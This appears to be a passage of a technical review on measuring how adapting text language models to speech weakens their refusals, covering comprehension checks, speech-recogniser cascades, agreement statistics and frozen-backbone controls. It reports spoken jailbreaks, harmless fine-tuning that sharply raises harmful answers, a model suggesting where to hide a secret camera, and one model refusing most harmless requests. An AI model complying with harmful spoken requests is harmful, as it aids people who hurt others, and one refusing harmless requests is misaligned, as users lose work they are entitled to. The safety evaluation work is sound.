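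The obvious check is to ask the model what the speaker wants instead of asking it to carry out the request. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety for Whom?* with 2,902 harmful requests, each spoken by a synthetic voice and paired with a short video filmed from the user's point of view. They told the models to name the requested action without judging it. Muse Spark 1.2 named the action correctly for 94.5% of the requests, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B for 75.3% and VITA-1.5 for 33.7%. Many of VITA-1.5's harmless replies are therefore probably due to its failure to identify the request.

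This test can overstate how well a model recognizes spoken requests. The question reveals that the recording contains a request, so a model that would normally just describe the audio may still pass. The test can also understate this ability, because some models may refuse to discuss a harmful request and the tester might count the refusal as a failure to understand.

Harmless spoken requests avoid both problems, because a model that carries them out must be treating speech as something to act on. In *SpeechJBB*, Voxtral carried out 96.0% of the harmless requests spoken in a single language, while SALMONN carried out 27.6% and refused 61.8%. SALMONN also refused 72.0% of the harmful requests. That would look fairly safe without the harmless requests for comparison, but it is only about ten percentage points above its refusal rate for harmless ones.

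### Asking whether the request is harmful

Han and colleagues also tested whether each model recognised the harm in a request. They asked it whether the requested action could cause harm and, if so, who would be harmed, how, and with what result. GPT-4.1 scored the answers out of five. A request counted as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least three on the harm questions. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the model understood the request and whether it refused. They are shown here as percentages of all requests for five of the nine models.

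| | Understood, refused | Not understood, refused | Understood, not refused | Not understood, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.1 | 7.2 | 35.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 7.1 | 26.7 | 12.8 | 53.4 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.4 | 64.5 |

VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused similar shares of the requests, 26.0% and 23.4%. But about five-sixths of VITA-1.5's refusals were of requests it had not understood, compared with two-fifths of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's. Gemini-3-Flash understood 70.7% of the requests but failed to refuse half of those. When asked about a request to record someone secretly, it correctly identified the intention and the harm to privacy, but when given the request itself, it suggested places to hide the camera.

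Overall, the nine models refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of those they did not. Understanding the harm makes a refusal more likely, but the models still failed to refuse about half of the requests they understood.

These results come from spoken requests, so they don't show whether speech caused the failures. A model that misses the harm in a spoken request may also miss it in a typed one. To attribute a failure to the audio, the tester has to ask the same questions about the typed prompt and look for requests the model understands only when typed.

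A model's answer about harm can also be inconsistent with its behaviour. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 refused the request about secret recording, yet judged the same request harmless when asked directly. The direct question is more informative when the model says the request is harmful, since a model that correctly describes the harm and then helps anyway can't have misheard the request completely. *VoxSafeBench* also uses direct questions to check whether models noticed other things in the audio, such as a child's voice. The leading models usually identified them when asked, but often didn't take them into account in ordinary replies.

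Information about harm can also appear in a model's activations, though Foo and Lee point out that this alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

### How mishearing changes the loss

Off-topic replies to misheard requests make the speech-input loss look smaller when the tester counts harmful answers and larger when the tester counts refusals. If the model hears "seal the car", its harmless advice lowers *c* but also counts as a missing refusal, even though the request it heard didn't call for one.

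Mishearing can also increase the number of harmful answers. The model may miss the word that would normally trigger a refusal but catch enough of the rest to give useful help. A judge that sees the original request can raise the count further by mistaking a reply about something else for a partial answer.

Sorting replies into more than two groups makes these cases easier to see. Ceccatelli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each reply as a refusal, an off-topic deflection or jailbroken, meaning it at least partly helped with the harmful request. An empty reply counts as a refusal, so a software failure could make a model look safe.

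Two people checked 180 replies. They agreed with each other on 86.7% of them, and the judge agreed with them 85.0% of the time on average. Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or jailbroken. The judge and a person disagreed about whether a reply was a refusal or jailbroken in only 2 of 360 comparisons. The refusal rate is therefore more reliable here than the split between deflections and jailbroken replies, where misheard requests are most likely to cause confusion.

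Deflections can make up a large share of replies that look safe. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, examined harmless replies from four small text models that had to answer harmful requests in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were real refusals, while in 51.5% the model blamed difficulties with the language or failed to produce a usable answer.

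#### Good comprehension without good refusals

Poor comprehension doesn't explain most of the harmful answers in *SpeechJBB*. The table compares harmful answers with two measures of comprehension for speech in a single language. All figures are percentages.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless requests carried out | Spoken maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 46.8 | 96.0 | 72.9 |
| SALMONN | 24.8 | 27.6 | 2.2 |
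| Gemma 4 | 24.2 | 86.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 87.3 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 | 76.6 | 97.9 |

Voxtral understood speech well, and Gemini 2.5 Pro understood it at least as well on the maths problems, yet Voxtral gave by far the largest number of harmful answers and Gemini the smallest. Gemma 4 solved few of the maths problems but carried out most of the harmless requests, so its low maths score probably reflects weak reasoning more than trouble understanding speech.

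The team also tested recordings that were harder to follow. On average, the models carried out 55.7% of harmless requests, down from 70.9%, which confirms that they understood less. Harmful answers rose from 16.39% to 20.92%, but they should have fallen if mishearing were the main influence. The experiment didn't include typed versions of the requests, so it can't show how much of this loss of safety came from speech.

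### Scoring only the requests a model understood

Aloufi and colleagues built a comprehension check into their safety scores. They tested Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio on typed and spoken versions of 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories. One synthetic voice, a neutral American woman's, read all the requests.

A judge model first decided whether each reply showed that the tested model had understood the request, and the team dropped the replies that didn't. The judge then sorted the rest into refusals, harmless replies that didn't refuse, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers. The comprehension-aware refusal rate is the share of the remaining replies that were refusals. The comprehension-aware harmful-answer rate is the share in the last two groups, so a risky answer counts as harmful even if it includes a warning.

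Only certain whole numbers of replies fit the category percentages, so the number of remaining requests can be estimated and the rates recalculated for all 1,400. The last row assumes that none of the dropped replies was harmful. This is likely, because the judge had found them irrelevant or confused.

| Spoken requests | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Requests kept (estimate) | 1,340 | 1,269 |
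| Refused, of those kept | 49.97% | 46.21% |
| Harmless without refusing, of those kept | 39.58% | 41.88% |
| Harmful, of those kept | 9.91% | 11.44% |
| Refused, of all 1,400 (estimate) | 48.4% | 42.0% |
| Harmful, of all 1,400 (estimate) | 9.6% | 10.4% |

The filter changes the comparison between the models because it removed more than twice as many of Qwen2-Audio's replies as of Phi-4-Multimodal's. Phi-4-Multimodal refused 3.8 points more often than Qwen2-Audio among the remaining replies, and about 6.4 points more often among all the requests.

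The filter also pushes up the refusal rate. The judge received only the text of the request and the reply, and its instructions let it count a refusal as understanding. A standard refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" fits any harmful request, so a misheard request stays in the results if the model refuses this way and drops out if the model gives a confused answer.

One member of the team checked a sample of the judge's decisions. On the safety test, the team member and the judge agreed on comprehension 96% of the time but on the four safety labels only 68%. A 1.5-point difference between the two models' harmful-answer rates means little when the labels are this uncertain.

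Aloufi and colleagues also report that safety was worse with speech than with text, by 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% for Qwen2-Audio. These are relative changes in a rate that the definition doesn't specify, so they don't show the speech-input loss in percentage points.

### What happens when testers drop misheard requests

Dropping misheard requests to remove the effect of mishearing can introduce a new error. In this invented example, a tester has 60 plain requests and 40 technical ones full of unusual words. The table gives the number of harmful answers.

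| Invented data | Plain (60) | Technical (40) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, typed | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Adapted model, typed | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Adapted model, spoken | 12 | 6 | 18 |

The adapted model misheard 30 of the 40 technical requests and gave harmless, off-topic replies to all of them. It heard the other ten correctly and answered six of them harmfully. Given the same ten requests as text, the original model answered two harmfully and the adapted model answered five harmfully.

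The result depends on where the tester drops the 30 misheard requests. Rates are in percent and losses in percentage points.

| Misheard requests | *a* | *b* | *c* | Adaptation loss | Speech-input loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 11.0 | 26.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 | −8.0 |
| Dropped from the spoken results only | 11.0 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 15.0 | −0.3 |
| Dropped from both of the adapted model's results | 11.0 | 15.7 | 25.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
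| Dropped from all three | 7.1 | 15.7 | 25.7 | 8.6 | 10.0 |

When all requests are counted, speech seems to make the model safer. Dropping the misheard requests from only the spoken results brings the speech-input loss close to zero, but only because *b* still includes 30 difficult requests that *c* does not. When both rates cover the same 70 requests, the loss is 10 points.

The original model's results need to be limited to the same 70 requests, even though it received no audio. Otherwise *b* − *a* compares results on 70 requests with results on all 100, and the adaptation loss comes out at 4.7 points instead of 8.6.

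Dropping the same requests from every condition makes the comparison fair, but only for the 70 requests that remain. This introduces selection bias because those 70 are not typical of the original 100. Adaptation did the most damage on technical requests, and most of those were dropped, so the adaptation loss is 8.6 points for the remaining requests but 15 for the full set. The typed results don't depend on whether the model heard the request correctly, so the tester can also report the adaptation loss for all 100.

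#### Selection bias in published results

Real filters don't remove requests evenly either. The percentages in Aloufi and colleagues' study imply that, for Phi-4-Multimodal, the filter kept all 100 requests about financial crime and all 100 about terrorism, but only 88 about child abuse. For Qwen2-Audio, it kept roughly 98 requests about animal abuse and 82 involving hate speech. The filter also checked each reply separately, so the typed results could include requests that it had removed from the spoken results.

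Nawal and colleagues show how much this can matter, although they changed the language of typed requests instead of using speech. Their models could open a web page before answering, and harmful answers were measured only when a model did so. The average rates for four commercial models were similar, at 46.5% in English and 44.9% in Haitian Creole, but they covered different requests because the models opened the page for many more requests in Haitian Creole. Among requests for which a model opened the page in both English and the other language, the harmful-answer rate was at least 19.4 points higher in every other language tested than in English.

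The safest approach is to exclude as few requests as possible. If the independent recogniser and a human listener agree that a recording is wrong, the tester can re-record it before running any model. If a recording is clear but the adapted model mishears it, the request should stay in the main results, because the model would mishear real users too. The tester can then add a second set of results for the requests that the model heard correctly, using the same requests in all three conditions and reporting how many were excluded for each topic and voice.

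## Transcribing first and asking the original model

Dropping misheard requests can leave an unrepresentative set. A tester can instead keep every request and estimate how the original model would have responded to the same recordings. The original model can't take audio, but it can answer transcripts from a speech recogniser, a setup called a cascade. Its results approximate the missing fourth measurement.

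Let *d* be the original model's harmful-answer rate on the transcripts. The total loss then splits in a second way:

*c* − *a* = (*d* − *a*) + (*c* − *d*)

The difference *d* − *a* measures the effect of transcription. The same model receives both the original written request and the recogniser's transcript, so the two rates can differ only because of unclear speech, background noise and the recogniser's mistakes. The difference *c* − *d* captures everything else, including damage to the backbone and a poor link between audio and text. A company choosing between a cascade and an adapted model would look at *c* − *d*, because it measures how much safety the company would lose by choosing the adapted model.

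The tester can also calculate (*c* − *d*) − (*b* − *a*) to estimate whether adaptation reduced safety more on spoken requests than on typed ones. A result near zero means the adapted model lost about as much safety on speech as on text. A large positive result means something goes wrong only with audio. The cascade can't show whether the projector or the backbone's weights are responsible, because the original model never receives audio.

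### LLaMA-Omni and its cascade

Chen and colleagues included such a cascade in their tests of voice assistants. They transcribed the speech with Whisper-large-v3 and gave the transcript to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model from which LLaMA-Omni was adapted. This gives four measurements on the same tasks.

| | Original, typed | Original, transcript | LLaMA-Omni, typed | LLaMA-Omni, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
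| AdvBench requests refused | 96.54% | 98.08% | 98.46% | 11.35% |
| Overall score out of 100 | 81.84 | 76.77 | 72.64 | 38.96 |

LLaMA-Omni's refusal rate on speech is 85.19 percentage points below the original model's on text. Transcription explains none of this gap, because the original model refused slightly more requests when it read transcripts (510 of 520) than when it read the original text (502). The recordings were therefore clear enough for a recogniser to transcribe almost every request in a form that the original model refused.

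The comparison also narrows down where LLaMA-Omni fails. Its speech encoder comes from Whisper-large-v3, the same recogniser that the cascade uses. Unless LLaMA-Omni's training changed the encoder substantially, the encoder's output contains enough information to transcribe the words, so the failure probably occurs later, in the projector or in how the backbone processes the projector's output.

Transcription hurt performance more on ordinary tasks, taking 5.07 points off the original model's overall score and 9.01 points off its score on one set of multiple-choice questions. With GPT-4o as the text model, the same recogniser took only 2.52 points off the overall score, and Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models cope better with transcription errors. A tester who builds the cascade on a stronger text model than the original will therefore underestimate how much transcription lowers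 the original model's scores.

### A fifth condition

The adapted model can read transcripts too. Let *e* be its harmful-answer rate on the recogniser's transcripts. The total loss now has three parts:

*c* − *a* = (*d* − *a*) + (*e* − *d*) + (*c* − *e*)

The middle part, *e* − *d*, is the adaptation loss measured on transcripts instead of the original text. The last part, *c* − *e*, compares the adapted model's replies to a recording with its replies to the recogniser's transcript of it.

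This invented example has four models adapted from the same original. The recordings are noisy for model R and clear for the other three. Rates are in percent and differences are in percentage points.

| Invented data | *a* | *d* | *b* | *e* | *c* | *d* − *a* | *e* − *d* | *c* − *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4 | 5 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Model Q | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
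| Model R | 4 | 14 | 5 | 15 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Model S | 4 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 22 | 1 | 16 | 1 |

Model P has a damaged backbone, which the typed prompts alone would have shown. Of models Q, R and S, only Q has a bad link between audio and text. The three basic measurements suggest the same fault in R and S, because all three models have an adaptation loss of one point and a speech-input loss of at least 12 points.

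The problem with Model R is its recordings, so a better link wouldn't help much. Even the original model gives harmful answers ten percentage points more often when it reads transcripts of those recordings, perhaps because noise hid the words that would have triggered a refusal and left the rest of the request clear.

Model S refuses requests in clean writing but not in transcripts, which may lack punctuation or contain odd spellings. The original model handles the same transcripts well, so adaptation has made the refusals fragile. Without *e*, model S would look just like model Q, and its developers might spend months on the projector instead of giving the backbone the more varied safety training it needs.

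### The recogniser and the adapted model make different mistakes

The cascade is only an approximation because the recogniser and the adapted model don't mishear the same things. Chen and colleagues' tests with imperfect speech show this for LLaMA-Omni, although it shares an encoder and an original text model with the cascade. When speakers corrected themselves in the middle of a question ("the nocebo... I mean, the placebo"), LLaMA-Omni's score for answering ordinary questions fell by 17.9% and the cascade's by 2.8%. With mispronounced words, the falls were closer, at 18.6% and 14.5%.

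Recognisers also differ in accuracy. Ivry and Watanabe transcribed unsafe spoken dialogues with two sizes of Whisper. The large version's word error rate was 1.5% to 2.3%, depending on how severe the unsafe content was, and the small version's was 3.0% to 6.5%. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark of speech and audio models, gives an example from a television comedy. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe left out most of a conversation that the older Whisper-1 transcribed in full.

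These differences affect *c* − *d* and *c* − *e*. If only the adapted model misrecognises a request, its harmless reply lowers *c*, and the link between audio and text looks safer than it is. If only the recogniser makes an error, *d* and *e* fall instead, and the link looks less safe than it is.

One check is to run the cascade with two recognisers of different quality. If *d* barely changes, transcription errors probably have little effect on refusals. Another is to have the adapted model transcribe each recording and give those transcripts to the original model. The errors in these transcripts should be closer to the ones the adapted model makes when it answers, though a model may process speech differently in the two tasks. If the original model refuses a request in both the recogniser's transcript and the adapted model's, but the adapted model answers the recording, mishearing is an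 unlikely explanation.

The cascades in *AHELM* put the transcript between markers that label it as transcribed audio, next to an instruction to listen and reply. A plain typed request has neither, so *d* − *a* would include the effect of the markers. To avoid this, the tester can put the true text between the same markers when measuring *a*.

### Do speech models behave like cascades?

Billa compared speech models with cascades example by example to find out whether the models do anything that a cascade doesn't. His cascade equivalence hypothesis is that when the transcript contains all the information a task requires, a speech model and a cascade with the same backbone should give the same answer to every example, including the same wrong answers.

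To define such tasks, Billa uses a quantity called the acoustic surplus:

Δ*I*<sub>*Y*</sub> = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

Here *A* is the recording, *T* is its transcript and *Y* is the correct label. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually in bits. The surplus is how much more the recording reduces uncertainty about the label than the transcript does. It can't be negative, because the transcript comes from the recording.

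Suppose half of a set of remarks are sarcastic, and only the tone of voice shows which. The recording provides one bit of information about the label and the transcript provides none, so the surplus is one bit. If the task is instead to name the subject of each remark, the transcript may contain all the information needed, in which case the surplus is zero.

Billa expected almost no surplus for classifying news stories by topic, judging whether a film review is positive, and answering commonsense questions, but a larger one for recognising emotion and sarcasm in television dialogue. He tested four speech models on these tasks. For each of the three with public weights, he built a matched cascade by connecting Whisper to what he took to be the model's backbone. In all the tasks used to measure agreement, the systems chose from a fixed list of labels, and none of these tasks involved harmful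 requests or refusals.

#### Measuring agreement

Two systems can agree often just by chance, especially if both favour the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

The observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, is the share of examples on which both systems give the same answer. The expected agreement, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two systems each label half the reviews positive, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance.

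These are the kappas between each speech model and its matched cascade on two of the tasks.

| | Topic of news stories | Emotion in dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Ultravox | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.85 | 0.23 |

To see how high agreement could go, Billa also compared two cascades that differed only in the size of the recogniser. Their kappa was 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks where the words alone should be enough. Ultravox reached that range on news topics but not on commonsense questions (0.78) or film reviews (0.75), so it behaves much like a cascade, but not exactly like one.

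The errors are more informative, since two good systems will agree on most easy examples however they work. When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news story wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In 81% of these shared errors, the transcription was correct. For example, both systems labeled a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of science and technology, a mistake that came from the text model rather than the audio.

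#### Why the backbone has to match

Ultravox's kappa on commonsense questions was 0.65 against a cascade built on a different text model, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.78 against one built on Ultravox's own backbone. Billa gives this difference of 0.13 as the largest distortion that a mismatched backbone caused, but his results for sarcasm show a larger one, from 0.25 to 0.55. A mismatch could distort a comparison of refusals even more, because text models differ so much in how often they refuse.

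This also weakens Billa's conclusion that Qwen2-Audio processes sentiment differently from a cascade. On film reviews, Qwen2-Audio's agreement with the supposedly matched cascade was only 0.54 (kappa), compared with 0.62 when the cascade used the mismatched model. But the supposedly matched cascade used Qwen2-7B, whose role as Qwen2-Audio's backbone is disputed.

#### Noise

Billa also added the sound of many people talking in the background. When these voices were as loud as the speaker, the best cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy on the tasks where the words alone should be enough. The speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on film reviews and commonsense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade on film reviews to 5.6 points behind.

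Billa attributes the cascade's advantage to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. In a safety test with noisy recordings, *c* − *d* would therefore partly measure how much better Whisper handles noise.

#### Text inside the speech model

Billa then looked for signs that a speech model forms something like a transcript internally. At the last layer of Ultravox's backbone, he converted the activations at the audio positions into the words they most resembled. Only about a third of these words appeared in the true transcript. He gave this text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, creating a cascade in which Ultravox served as the recogniser.

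On news topics, this cascade agreed with Ultravox with a kappa of 0.94, slightly higher than the cascade with Whisper. On film reviews and commonsense questions, the kappa was only 0.14 and 0.25. A few words such as "football" can identify a topic, but a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. A model may refuse some requests because of a single word and others because of their exact wording, so the method could work for blunt requests and fail for subtle ones.

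In a further experiment, Billa removed the directions in the activations that best predicted the words. Accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on every task for both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics by only four points. Billa concludes that the models need an internal form of the text. But the removal may have caused broader damage. Guessing among four topics would be right about 25% of the time, so accuracy near zero suggests that the models could no longer produce a usable answer.

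### What carries over to refusals

The words of a plainly harmful request are enough to show that a model should refuse it, regardless of who is speaking or how they sound. The acoustic surplus is therefore close to zero, and the hypothesis predicts that an adapted model will refuse the same requests as its matched cascade.

LLaMA-Omni is a clear counterexample. Its cascade refused 510 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and LLaMA-Omni refused 59. Even if all 59 were among the 510, the two systems would have agreed on only 69 requests, which gives a kappa of about 0.005. The hypothesis assumes that two systems with the same information will use it in the same way. That assumption may be reasonable for sorting news stories, but it fails when a request triggers a refusal in writing but not in speech.

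Ultravox's close match with its cascade therefore doesn't show that the two would refuse the same requests. To find out, a tester would have to give both the same harmful recordings and compare the replies.

Kappa can be low in such a test when both systems refuse nearly everything. Suppose two systems each refuse 96 of 100 harmful requests, with 93 refused by both and one refused by neither. They agree on 94 requests, but at these refusal rates they would agree on 92.3% by chance, so kappa is only 0.22. If each had refused half of the requests and they had still agreed on 94, kappa would be 0.88. The tester should therefore report kappa alongside the number of requests refused by both systems, by only the first, by only the second, and by neither.

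Comparing wrong answers is also less useful when the only labels are "refused" and "not refused", because there is only one way to be wrong. Billa left the film reviews out of that analysis for the same reason. Sorting the failures into harmful answers, partial help and deflections would make the comparison more useful.

### Cascades in safety benchmarks

*AHELM* includes three cascades in its safety test, which uses spoken jailbreaks that an earlier study devised against GPT-4o. The cascades use different speech recognisers but the same text model, GPT-4o. They refused between 97.8% and 98.9% of the requests, so the choice of recogniser made little difference. Two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4%. Among the other speech models, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3%, Qwen2.5-Omni 51.1% and Qwen2-Audio 46.7%.

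The cascades look far safer than most of the speech models, but this is weak evidence about the effect of speech input. GPT-4o is not the original model behind Gemini or Qwen2-Audio, which might have refused just as few of the same jailbreaks in writing. *AHELM* also raises the possibility that OpenAI had fixed this weakness, which would have helped every system built on GPT-4o. Comparing the cascades with GPT-4o Audio is more useful, and shows almost no difference. Even that pair may not be matched, since OpenAI reveals little about how it builds its models.

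*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested models on spoken requests to use software tools for harmful purposes such as fraud and harassment. It compared three speech models with three cascades built on Whisper, in English and six Indian languages. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

| | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper + Gemma 3 27B | 59.56 | 38.20 |
| Whisper + Qwen3 8B | 55.97 | 46.47 |
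| Whisper + Llama 3.3 70B | 38.97 | 47.08 |
| Kimi-Audio | 51.78 | 2.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19.72 | 4.70 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.45 | 15.28 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that speech models are less safe than cascades. In the Indian languages, every cascade refused more than twice as often as every speech model. In English, however, Kimi-Audio refused more requests than the cascade with Llama 3.3, and the three cascades, which shared a recogniser, differed from one another by more than 20 points. The choice of text model clearly has a large effect, and none of the cascades uses a text model that any of the speech models was built from. Kimi-Audio's sharp drop in refusals outside English could come from its speech training, or its original text model may already have been weak in those languages. Testing typed requests in the same languages would help separate these explanations.

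The refusal rates also depend on an instruction, included in every prompt, to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the rates for the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 cascades fell by about three quarters, while those for Kimi-Audio and the Qwen3 cascade fell less. Including the instruction could therefore change how the systems rank.

Jain and colleagues measured the effect of transcription errors only for harmless tool use. Replacing Whisper's transcripts with the true text improved the cascades' accuracy in filling in the details of a request by at least 24% in the Indian languages other than Hindi. Making the same replacement for the harmful requests would give *d* − *a* for refusals.

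### When the voice should change the answer

For some requests, an adapted model should behave differently from its cascade. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests that are harmless from a sober adult, such as how to use a power drill or start a car, and changes only the voice. If the speaker sounds like a child or slurs their words, the model should take that into account. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach with requests from seven everyday situations, each spoken in a child's voice and an adult's.

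A plain transcript leaves out the child's voice, so the cascade will explain how to use the drill. A speech model that gave the same answer would fail, and Billa's measure would count a model that adjusted its answer for a child as diverging from the cascade. Testers should keep these requests separate from the plainly harmful ones, for which a difference from the cascade is a warning sign.

The cascade can still serve as a reference if the tester writes the missing information into the transcript. *VoxSafeBench* did this by adding sentences such as "The speaker is a child" and giving the edited transcripts to three text models. The table shows the percentage of replies that took the speaker's condition into account for the best of these models and the best speech model.

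| | Text model, told in writing | Speech model, from the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 92.5 | 49.3 |
| Slurred speech | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Angry voice | 88.8 | 20.0 |

GPT-4o-Audio never took the child's voice into account, although every prompt included a reminder that the speaker's identity and manner might matter.

The speech models were not adapted from these text models, so the gaps don't show what adaptation did. A tester could instead give the written description to the original model, the one the speech model was adapted from. If the original responds sensibly but the adapted model ignores the voice, typing the description to the adapted model can show whether it can still respond sensibly. If the original also ignores the description, it never had the behaviour, so adaptation can't have removed it.

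A cascade without the description is useful for checking the test itself. *AHELM* used its cascades this way on a test of emotion in television dialogue, the same collection that Billa used. The cascades scored between 54% and 57%, and the best speech model scored 52%. The words must have revealed much of the emotion, so the collection is a poor test of whether a model uses tone. If a cascade with plain transcripts does well on a safety test that is supposed to depend on the voice, the wording of the requests probably contains the clue.

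## Controls that change the training or the activations

A cascade cannot show whether the projector or the backbone's changed weights cause the problem. Researchers who train the model can freeze the backbone and see whether the problem remains. Those with only the finished weights can change the model's activations while it processes a request and measure the effect on its refusals.

### Freezing the backbone

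If the backbone is frozen and the set-up for typed input matches the original model's, the adaptation loss is zero and any loss comes from speech input. That loss must arise in the encoder, the projector, or the way the unchanged backbone responds to vectors unlike those in its refusal training. Freezing also rules out backbone damage that appears only with audio, which the three basic measurements can't rule out.

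*DeSTA2.5-Audio* describes a model of this kind, built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3. Its developers froze both and trained only the adapter between them, which has 131 million of the model's 8.8 billion weights. The model refused 511 of the 520 spoken AdvBench requests, and a cascade of the same recogniser and text model refused 510. LLaMA-Omni, built on the same text model, refused 59.

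DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a transcript, so this doesn't show that freezing alone protects refusals of spoken requests. When a small detector finds speech in a recording, Whisper transcribes it, and the backbone receives the transcript as ordinary text tokens alongside 64 vectors from the adapter. The model may therefore refuse a spoken request because of the transcript.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) describes another experiment, which shifted some of the activations in speech models to change what they perceive. The paper reports that this worked for only one of eight spoken languages in DeSTA2.5-Audio, possibly because the transcript still revealed the real language.

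A tester could run DeSTA2.5-Audio without the transcript, or pair a harmful recording with the transcript of a harmless one. If the model still refused, the adapter's vectors must have been enough to cause the refusal. If it didn't, the tester would also have to check whether it understood the recording, because the developers trained it on speech with transcripts and it may understand little without them.

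Ultravox is a simpler case because it receives no transcript. Foo and Lee tested version 0.4.1, built on Llama 3.1 8B. Fixie AI writes on its page for the larger 0.4.1 model that training changed only the adapter, and the 8B model's backbone was frozen too. According to the *Model Card for Ultravox*, the developers also trained the encoder for version 0.6. Typed prompts don't use the encoder, so the adaptation loss should still be zero, but a speech-input loss in version 0.6 could come from the encoder as well as the adapter.

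In Foo and Lee's tests, Ultravox refused 83% of harmful spoken prompts and DeSTA2.5-Audio refused 87%. Both use a frozen Llama 3.1 8B backbone, so testing that text model on written versions of the same prompts would have given the refusal rate for typed prompts for both.

#### A baseline for forgetting

A frozen backbone can also show how much of a measured loss is forgetting. DeSTA2.5-Audio compares several versions trained on 500,000 examples each, some with a frozen backbone and others with a LoRA correction. It also varies which text model wrote the training answers, and measures the forgetting rate from *Speech-IFEval*.

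| Backbone | Training answers written by | Instructions followed | Forgetting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.51% | −2.15% |
| LoRA | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.17% | −2.52% |
| Frozen | Qwen2.5 7B | unusable output | – |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5 7B | 84.07% | −10.11% |

The backbone in the first row was frozen, so its rate of −2.15% can't be due to forgetting and must come from the speech input, the reference system or chance. The LoRA version trained on the same answers had a rate of −2.52%, only 0.37 points worse. Without the frozen version for comparison, the full 2.52% would have looked like forgetting.

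The frozen version trained on Qwen2.5's answers eventually produced repetitive or meaningless text. Its backbone was still the original Llama and would have answered typed prompts normally, so a bad adapter alone can ruin a model's replies to speech. This version might have scored as very safe on a test that counted only harmful answers.

Comparing frozen and LoRA versions doesn't isolate the backbone completely, because each version also trains its own adapter. The comparison in the table didn't measure refusals either.

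### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Roh and colleagues kept the audio parts fixed and changed the backbone. They took three models that already accepted speech, trained a LoRA adapter for each backbone on harmless recordings of questions with answers, and merged the adapters into the weights. The encoder's output for a given recording was the same before and after training, so any new harmful answers had to come from changes in the backbone.

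The effect depended heavily on the choice of harmless training data. Some selections made the models slightly safer, while one raised Kimi-Audio's harmful-answer rate from 4.62% to 87.12%. That was the highest figure and isn't typical.

For two of the models, the team also trained on typed transcripts of the same selected questions, changing only the form of the training input. The table gives the rates of harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench requests, which were spoken in every test.

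| | Before training | After audio training | After text training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | 2.12% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 16.35% |

Audio Flamingo 3 became less safe after training on recordings and safer after training on the same words as text. Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe after both, and more so after text training. Since the text training involved no audio, it must have changed weights that the model also uses to refuse spoken requests.

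Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models pass audio to the backbone. In their view, Audio Flamingo 3's projector compresses speech into a region far from text, so only audio training disturbs refusals of spoken requests. They describe Qwen2.5-Omni as passing on the encoder's output unchanged, which would keep speech and text closer together. But Foo and Lee intervened on a projector in Qwen2.5-Omni, so that description may be wrong. Both models have a Qwen2.5-7B backbone, but their speech training also differed, and two models are too few to identify the cause.

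The amount of training data also had an irregular effect. With larger selections of recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was 12.50% and then 2.69%, while Audio Flamingo 3's was 14.23% and then 32.12%. The paper gives one result for each condition, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the gap between 9.42% and 16.35%. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

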